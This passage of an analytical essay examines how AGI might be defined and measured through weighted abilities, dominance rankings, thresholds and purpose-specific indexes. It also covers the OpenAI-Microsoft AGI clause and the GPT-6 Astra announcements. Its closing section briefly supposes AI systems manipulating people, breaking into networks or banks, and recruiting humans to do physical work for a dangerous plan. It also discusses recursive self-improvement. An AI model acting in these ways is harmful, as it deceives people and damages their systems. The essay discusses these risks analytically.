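|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 27 | 58 |
| In between | 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
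| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| In between | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | – | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 beats or ties with GPT-4 under every rule, but its own overall score ranges from 58 to 0, mainly because it scores zero for storing long-term memories. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16. A floor of 1 per cent would give it about 39. The scores of 0, 16 and 39 differ only because of how the zero is treated.

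The last row is Fourati's preferred measure, which averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This avoids relying on a single value of p, but the result still depends on the range chosen. Averaging only from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 roughly 45 instead of 24.

Fourati defends the figure of 24 by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored close to it on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (10 and 18 per cent). This is weak support, because one can find a benchmark to match almost any number. In Fourati's appendix, GPT-5.1's scores on 17 benchmarks range from 1 to 94 per cent.

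High scores can also offset low ones within each domain. GPT-5's 60 per cent for auditory processing comes mostly from full marks in speech recognition, which carries 40 per cent of that domain's weight. Fourati calculates that GPT-5 would get 33 per cent if the domain's five parts had equal weights, and that a geometric mean would bring it close to zero, because it scored nothing for rhythm, music or telling speech sounds apart. Whether GPT-5 is judged to hear fairly well or hardly at all depends on how the same scores are combined.

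Some tasks give a reason to choose one rule over another. Suppose each score is the percentage chance that a system succeeds at one step, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. Fetching a cup for an upset friend might require all four abilities. P would succeed 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 14 per cent of the time, and Q about 28 per cent. For a video call, which needs everything except grasping, P would succeed about 68 per cent of the time and Q about 37 per cent. If each task needed only one ability, the ordinary average would correctly measure how often the system succeeds.

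Fourati's case for strict rules therefore holds for tasks that need every ability at once, but not for intelligence in general. A blind professor who averaged 90 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' test would have a geometric mean of zero, the same as someone who could do nothing. Fourati also cites the positive manifold as evidence that abilities depend on one another, but such dependence is only one possible explanation for it.

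### Attempts to find principled weights

The best-known attempt to avoid choosing weights by hand comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in 2007 that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They give an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.

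The idea is attractive because it covers all environments and gives simple ones more weight, much as scientists prefer simple theories. But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, called the reference machine. Suppose that on one machine the shortest program takes 20 bits for a speech environment and 30 for a grasping environment. Speech then counts 1,024 times as much as grasping, because each extra bit halves the weight. On another machine with a built-in physics simulator, grasping might take 15 bits and speech 25, which would reverse the ratio.

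Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, cites a proof that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any software agent optimal by this measure. Requiring a simple reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because choosing a standard of simplicity for machines raises it again. Like Chollet's formula, the measure can't be computed exactly, although researchers have built working approximations.

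Bennett also objects that software has no level of ability apart from the hardware it runs on and the environment in which people judge its success. The same control program might lift a cup with one robot hand and crush it with another. This objection applies most obviously to grasping, but a speech system's results also depend on its microphone.

Economic value is a more practical basis for weights. If employers pay more for tasks that need skilled hands, grasping gets more weight. This makes sense for predicting how AI will affect employment, but pay depends on scarcity as well as usefulness. If robots became good at grasping, the work would probably become cheaper and the weight of grasping would fall, so a robot's score could go down because robots had improved. Pay also leaves out unpaid work, such as a parent working out why a baby is crying. And a nurse's salary covers manual skill,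 listening and sympathy together, with no obvious way to divide it.

Another option is to weight abilities by how often people use them, but the result depends on whether use is measured in hours or occasions. Suppose that in one day a person spends 16 hours seeing, 10 using their hands, 4 listening to speech and 2 reading people's emotions. Grasping gets 10 of the 32 hours, or 31 per cent, and Q scores higher than P. If the same person picks things up 3,000 times and hears 20,000 words, counting occasions gives grasping less than 15 per cent, and P scores higher. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Most people rarely have to comfort someone after a death, but being able to do so matters a great deal.

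None of these methods gives weights that someone with a different purpose would have to accept.

### Is AGI relative to a set of tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a formal argument for this dependence. Majumdar proposes replacing the claim "system A is AGI" with the claim that A is AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a performance measure and a budget of resources such as computing power. The distribution serves as the weights, since it specifies how likely each task is to come up.

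Majumdar then lists nine conditions for AGI, including adapting to new tasks, using tools and benefiting from earlier experience. The breadth condition requires a system to reach a set standard on a large enough share of tasks drawn from the distribution, for instance at least 95 per cent.

Majumdar's main theorem is that a system can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly. This is valid but proves little about reasonable weights, because nobody would call a single-task test a test of general intelligence. P and Q are better evidence, since neither 10 nor 25 per cent is an absurd weight for grasping.

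A further theorem shows that a small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from qualifying. Suppose a system passes 97 per cent of tasks and needs 95 per cent to qualify. If testers give an extra 3 per cent of the test to a task that it always fails, its pass rate falls to 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94 per cent, and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but that is true only of systems right at the threshold. In this example, the extra share has to be more than about 2 per cent, and for a system that passes 99.9 per cent of tasks, it has to be nearly 5 per cent.

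Majumdar also proves that if testers can choose any distribution over a finite list of tasks, the lowest average they can give a system is its score on its worst task. That score is 20 for P and 70 for Q, as in the last row of the table of means. A system that scored at least 90 on every task on the list would average at least 90 under every distribution. A claim of AGI that doesn't depend on the distribution is therefore demanding but still meaningful, although Majumdar takes the proof to rule out such a notion. Hendrycks and colleagues' requirement of full marks is demanding in the same way.

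The claim would still depend on the list of tasks, and no system could succeed at every task imaginable. But that dependence doesn't make a statement arbitrary. It is a fact that P beats Q when grasping counts for 10 per cent, and someone who needs a system for video calls can use it.

### Comparisons that hold under every weighting

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that because many weightings are equally plausible, any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary. But some comparisons come out the same under every weighting, so there can still be facts about which of two systems is more capable.

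Everyone will agree on which of two systems ranks higher, whatever weights they use, exactly when one dominates the other, as the centre fielders dominated the blogger by being better at every baseball skill. If a system scores lower than its rival on even one ability, giving that ability all the weight puts it behind. Dominance also still holds after any change of units that keeps the scores in the same order, whereas a ranking by weighted average can change. The ranking is also the same under all the generalised means.

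In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17 benchmarks in Fourati's appendix, which range from science questions to reading charts and writing software. People can disagree about how much weight chart reading deserves and still agree that Gemini 3 Pro did better.

A model that leads on almost every benchmark can be ranked almost as safely as one that leads on all of them. Gemini 3 Pro also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 16 of the 17 benchmarks and lost on the other, a test of fixing software, by 76.2 to 76.3. If the other 16 had equal weights, the software test would need more than 99 per cent of the total weight to put GPT-5.1 ahead. The ranking does depend on the weights, but no sensible weights reverse it.

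One system is more likely to dominate another, meaning it is better at every ability, when the abilities are more positively correlated. For two people picked at random, the chance that one is better at all four of four uncorrelated abilities is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5 per cent. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, the chance rises to 40 per cent. With ten abilities, the two figures are about 0.2 per cent and 18 per cent. Strong positive correlations also make the choice of weights matter less.

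Bennett compares systems without weights by using a version of dominance, in which A is more adaptable than B if it can complete every task that B can and some others. This leaves many pairs unranked. For example, a person and a pocket calculator can each do things the other can't. The result also depends on which tasks are listed, and none of the 17 benchmarks on which Gemini 3 Pro leads involves picking anything up.

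People can also agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. If everyone choosing a system for a call centre thinks grasping should count for less than 15 per cent, they will all prefer P to Q, even if they disagree about the other weights. If the people running a care home all want grasping to count for at least 30 per cent, they will all prefer Q.

Dominance can't show the size of a difference. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over its predecessor was 1.9 points on a test of common sense in many languages and 61.3 on a test of understanding what is on a computer screen. Depending on the weights, its overall lead could be almost anything between those two figures. A claim that AI became twice as intelligent in a year therefore requires a scale with weights, even if every new model beats the last one at everything.

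## Can AGI be defined without a single scale?

People who weight abilities differently might still agree on whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a system reasons and follows speech better than experts do but drops 40 of every 100 unfamiliar cups it tries to lift. Its average score depends heavily on how much weight grasping gets. One could respond by requiring a minimum in every ability, building an index for a stated purpose, measuring how broad a system's abilities are, or giving up the category of AGI.

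### A minimum in every ability

AGI can be defined by a list of abilities with a threshold for each, so that nobody has to decide how much good reasoning makes up for poor grasping. A driving test works the same way, since excellent parking doesn't make up for going through a red light. Hendrycks and colleagues set a rule of this kind by requiring full marks in ten domains. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has given a looser version, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

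This rule needs no weights, but someone still has to choose the list of abilities and the thresholds. R fails if it has to lift 90 cups out of 100 but passes if 50 are enough. It may also qualify if the list leaves out grasping. Adding an ability to the list can disqualify systems but never admit new ones, so a company that wants to announce AGI has a reason to shorten the list, and a sceptic has a reason to lengthen it.

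Thresholds seem less arbitrary when they reflect what nearly everyone can do. Suppose scores on ten abilities follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5. If each threshold is the level that 95 per cent of adults reach, about three-quarters of adults pass all ten, far more than if each threshold were the median. R would fail because it can't lift nearly any cup, as almost all adults can, but people with paralysed hands would fail too.

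A long list of tests also magnifies measurement error. If a system has the ability to pass every test but has a 5 per cent chance of failing each one through bad luck, it will pass all of them 60 per cent of the time on a list of ten, but only 13 per cent on a list of forty. Testers can allow second attempts, but then some systems without the ability will pass by luck.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject any definition of AGI that takes humans as its standard. They argue that humans aren't general, because evolution made us good at what we needed for survival and we don't notice what we can't do. In their example, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and ordinary computers beat him easily. Hassabis and Elon Musk have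 replied that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains are short of all three.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human abilities are limited, but "general" rarely means "universal". A general hospital treats most common illnesses, and nobody calls the name contradictory because it can't treat all of them. Their better objection is that a human standard may encourage researchers merely to imitate people. But a human standard used as a minimum sets no upper limit, so a system could exceed people at reasoning by any amount.

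### An index for a stated purpose

Choosing a purpose can determine how much weight each ability gets, which the idea of general intelligence doesn't. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote in 2005 that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people get paid for. The same system might score highly on an index of legal work and poorly on an index of care work without contradiction, because the two indexes weight abilities differently.

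People can also check such an index against results. If an index of worker replacement is any good, systems with higher scores should take over more work.

Even when the purpose is clear, how the abilities combine is still an open question. In a care home, ten carers might each spend six hours a day lifting and dressing residents and four hours talking and planning. R can do the talking and planning, which is 40 per cent of the hours. If the manager can separate the two kinds of work, six carers can do all the lifting and dressing, and R replaces the other four. But if carers reassure residents mostly while helping them out of bed, R may replace nobody.

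Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody can assess a system against most economically valuable work, because the list of tasks keeps growing. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they measure prices and deal with it by sampling goods and updating the sample, and testers could do the same with jobs.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to using economic definitions of AGI as research goals. They argue that these definitions reduce scientific, engineering and social questions to a measure of money, and that researchers adopt such goals because of incentives rather than the goals' merit. This is a good reason not to make one economic index the goal of a whole field, but it is a weaker objection to a government using one to estimate how many clerks will lose their jobs.

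The main drawback of this approach is that there are as many kinds of AGI as there are purposes, so "AGI" is uninformative unless the purpose is stated, as in "AGI for office work". Even then, "can replace most office workers" is clearer than either term.

### Measuring generality itself

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop asking how intelligent a model is and ask how broadly and reliably it performs. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that we want systems able to do many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property which explains success. They keep only the first. For a finite list of tasks, their basic measure is

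generality = Σ Q(t) × f(t),

where f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the probability that the task comes up.

This has the advantage of avoiding the dispute over g, because a model can score well whether one ability or a thousand unrelated skills produced its success. Testers can also add new tasks as people find new uses for AI. But Q determines the weight of each ability, as the distribution of tasks does in Majumdar's definition of AGI. If R succeeds at 60 per cent of grasping tasks and 97 per cent of all others, its generality is about 95 per cent when grasping makes up a twentieth of the tasks and 78.5 per cent when it makes up half.

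Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing a model on n tasks instead of one reduces the error in the estimate by a factor of √n. That comparison is right, but in their final formula the remaining error falls as 1/√(n × m), where m is the number of questions per task. This implies that asking enough questions about a few tasks would bring the error close to zero. An earlier step in their proof includes a second source of error, which shrinks only as tasks are added. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, a sample of nine tasks leaves a standard error of at least 10 points, however many questions each contains. Adding thousands of written questions therefore can't make up for leaving out physical tasks such as grasping a cup.

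An average also hides whether a model fails at hard tasks or easy ones. To capture this, Dhar and colleagues plot the share of tasks a model succeeds at, ψ(h), against their difficulty, h. They then calculate a spread S from

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at, and use 1/S as a second measure of generality. They intend a high value to mean that a model succeeds reliably up to some difficulty and then fails.

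The formula can give a more capable system a lower generality score. Generality is 1 ÷ S, and for a system that succeeds at everything up to difficulty H and at nothing harder, S² is H³ ÷ 12. A system with a limit of 6 scores about 0.24. A system with a limit of 12 scores about 0.08, although it can do everything the first can and much more. A better formula would measure how gradually success declines as difficulty rises, rather than how widely the successes are spread.

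Even a corrected version would need a single scale of difficulty, which is almost as hard to justify as a single scale of intelligence. Lifting a cup is much easier than proving a theorem for people, but harder for R. If testers measure difficulty by human effort, R fails at easy tasks and looks erratic. If they measure it by how much computation a machine needs, grasping may rank near the top, and R looks like a general system that has reached its limit.

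Dhar and colleagues offer a way to evaluate models but do not set a threshold for AGI. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer would still have to choose that threshold.

### Giving up the category

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would replace the scale from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it thinks or acts like us. R is strange because a person who reasoned that well could almost certainly pick up a cup. On their view, we can't conclude from the dropped cups that R lacks general intelligence, or from its expert reasoning that it has a humanlike range of abilities.

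But familiarity depends on similarity, and judging similarity also requires weighting abilities. R resembles us closely if conversation counts most, but hardly at all if handling objects does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that the standard is centred on humans and think it better to say so openly, but they don't offer a way to calculate it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue instead that AGI is a bad goal for AI research as a whole. They don't claim that every definition of it must fail. In their view, the shared term makes researchers seem to agree about what they are trying to build when they don't. It also makes choices about values look technical, and developers who promise a general system can put off saying what it is for. They recommend pursuing many specific goals, trying several approaches to each, and giving more disciplines and the people affected a say. A team working on R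 might then aim to have it serve drinks in a hospital ward without spills, and ask nurses and patients whether they want that.

They concede that someone might find a definition that avoids these problems, and credit Google DeepMind's 2023 paper on levels of AGI with separating several disagreements that others had treated as one. They still think the word has become too closely tied to hype. Their objection is partly a prediction about how people will behave, which they support with examples but don't test. Researchers also chase scores on narrow benchmarks without mentioning AGI, so dropping the term would remove only part of the problem.

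If the field needs one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a more attractive aim than building AGI but no easier to measure, because people will weigh benefits such as helping a lonely person and curing a disease differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say communities should settle such questions democratically. This makes the choice of weights more legitimate, but communities would still have to choose them.

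Goldfeder and colleagues would aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. For example, they would ask how long R would need to learn to lift a cup better than a person, rather than whether it can lift one today.

They favour specialisation because a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, and because training on one task can harm performance on another. They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to do each job worse than a specialist would. Where a job requires several skills, engineers can connect several specialists. For example, R could direct a separate gripping system without ever learning to grasp.

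The argument about infinitely many tasks is weak, because nobody needs a system that can do all of them. Whether specialists outperform general systems on a realistic list of tasks is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. In Navasardyan and Davtyan's ranking, a small model designed for robotics beat many larger general models but came only sixth.

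SAI also keeps part of the old idea, because "any task humans can do" sets a minimum for every human ability, with time allowed for learning. Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify what makes a task useful, so someone still has to decide which tasks outside the human range count. Someone also has to decide how to combine learning speeds across tasks, and that choice can change which system ranks as faster. Suppose one system learns a new accent in 1 hour and a new grip in 10, while another takes 3 hours and 5. The second is faster by the arithmetic mean (4 hours against 5.5), but the first is faster by the geometric mean (3.2 hours against 3.9).

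### A contract that depended on AGI

A contract that depends on AGI needs a way to determine whether AGI has been reached. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Willison (2026) collected the successive versions of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

| Date | What the companies' terms said |
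|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. |
| 2023 | According to later press reports, AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run to 2030 whatever progress its technology made. |

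The reported profit test had little to do with any of the four capacities, since R could meet it by selling legal advice. It was also less clear than it looked, because it reportedly concerned the ability to make profits rather than profits already made, and two companies could disagree about that ability for as long as they could about intelligence.

Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published in October, the panel's decision would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods. Microsoft said who would decide but gave no list of abilities and no rule for combining them. When judging R, one expert could have treated grasping as essential and another could have ignored it, with a lot of money depending on the result.

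The amended deal that OpenAI (2026) announced in April gives the payments an end date and a cap. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the AGI clause is gone. The companies presented the changes as a way to gain certainty, and an end date is much easier to verify than the arrival of AGI.

### Announcements, and who gets to decide

When Brockman welcomed people to "the AGI era" in September 2026, his words therefore no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

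Users would first need to know which definition to apply. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) says that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) cites the charter's definition instead. R might well be smarter than humans in the ordinary sense and still be unable to do most paid work. The demonstrations Fried describes, such as formatting a contract and building a 3D game, all took place on a computer, so they did not test grasping.

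*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a procedure for settling claims like Brockman's. The procedure scores each definition on five criteria, then examines who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. It is meant for governments and others who have to decide whether to adopt a definition that someone else wrote.

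The paper tests this procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of ability, psychological tests or learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI has replaced workers. Better models may have changed some of these verdicts since. A single author chose and scored the definitions, so the exercise shows how the procedure works but not whether other people would reach the same result.

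The questions about authority are the most useful part. A company that profits from declaring AGI may be right, but others have good reason to want an outside check, such as the one the contract's panel would have provided. Under the procedure, the panel would have to decide and state how much grasping a cup matters.

Any law that applied to "AGI" would need the same details. If its definition required skilled hands, the law wouldn't cover R, even if R could break into banks. A rule about a particular danger can avoid this problem by naming the capacity that causes the danger. OpenAI already does this in its safety policy. Astra was the first model to reach the policy's "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests because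 of that one capacity, and didn't need to decide whether Astra was AGI.

### Forecasts of different things

Expert surveys cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gave even odds that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and even odds that labour would be fully automated by 2116. Both forecasts predate the models of 2026 and are poor evidence of when either will happen, but the 69-year gap between them shows how much the answer depends on which question is asked. Some of the gap may reflect the time employers would take to adopt the machines, and some may come from the experts' reactions to different wording.

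Two forecasts of AGI can differ only because one definition includes grasping. Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a model would score above 95 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' test by the end of 2028, but the test doesn't measure manual dexterity. Someone could agree with Khoja and also think that, if such a model exists by then, there is a 30 per cent chance that robots will handle objects as well as people do by the same date. Their forecast for a system with both abilities would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. The 50 and 15 per cent forecasts are consistent, although both could appear in headlines as "the chance of AGI by 2028".

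Averaging AGI forecasts that use different definitions is meaningless because the forecasts are about different events. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting specific results, such as the year in which a robot first lifts 95 of 100 unfamiliar cups.

### Which capacities do arguments about danger need?

In a 1965 passage quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for an intelligence explosion. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. If intelligence isn't a single quantity, there may seem to be nothing that could increase in this way.

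Some defenders of Good's argument reply that it works almost as well if intelligence is a bundle of capacities. Good's reasoning supports them, because after the first step it relies only on the design of machines. A system that is excellent at AI research could start the process even if it can't comfort a friend or hold a cup. To check whether progress is speeding up, researchers could measure how long each generation of AI takes to produce a better one, without scoring any of them for intelligence.

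The same defenders suggest that computing power may be the nearest thing to g among AI systems, because adding more of it has improved many skills at once. If so, the capacities needed for AI research may well improve together, as they do in written benchmarks, but manual dexterity might not improve with them.

A bundle does make the argument weaker in one respect, because a capacity that lags behind can slow down the rest. If AI does a share a of the research work and does it s times as fast as people, while the remaining work goes on at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

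1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s).

If AI does 90 per cent of the work 100 times as fast, research speeds up only about ninefold, because the other 10 per cent takes most of the remaining time. If AI does 99 per cent, the speed-up is about fiftyfold. The effect of poor grasping therefore depends on how much of the work requires hands, which is very little for writing and testing software but a great deal for building chip factories.

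Other dangers require different capacities. A system that manipulates people would benefit from following speech and reading emotional cues, while a system that breaks into computer networks needs neither. Astra reached OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity although it failed most of the counting questions in Su and colleagues' test. Likewise, the fact that R drops cups gives a bank little reason to feel safe from it. Even if a plan required hands, R might not need its own, because it could pay or persuade people to do the physical work.
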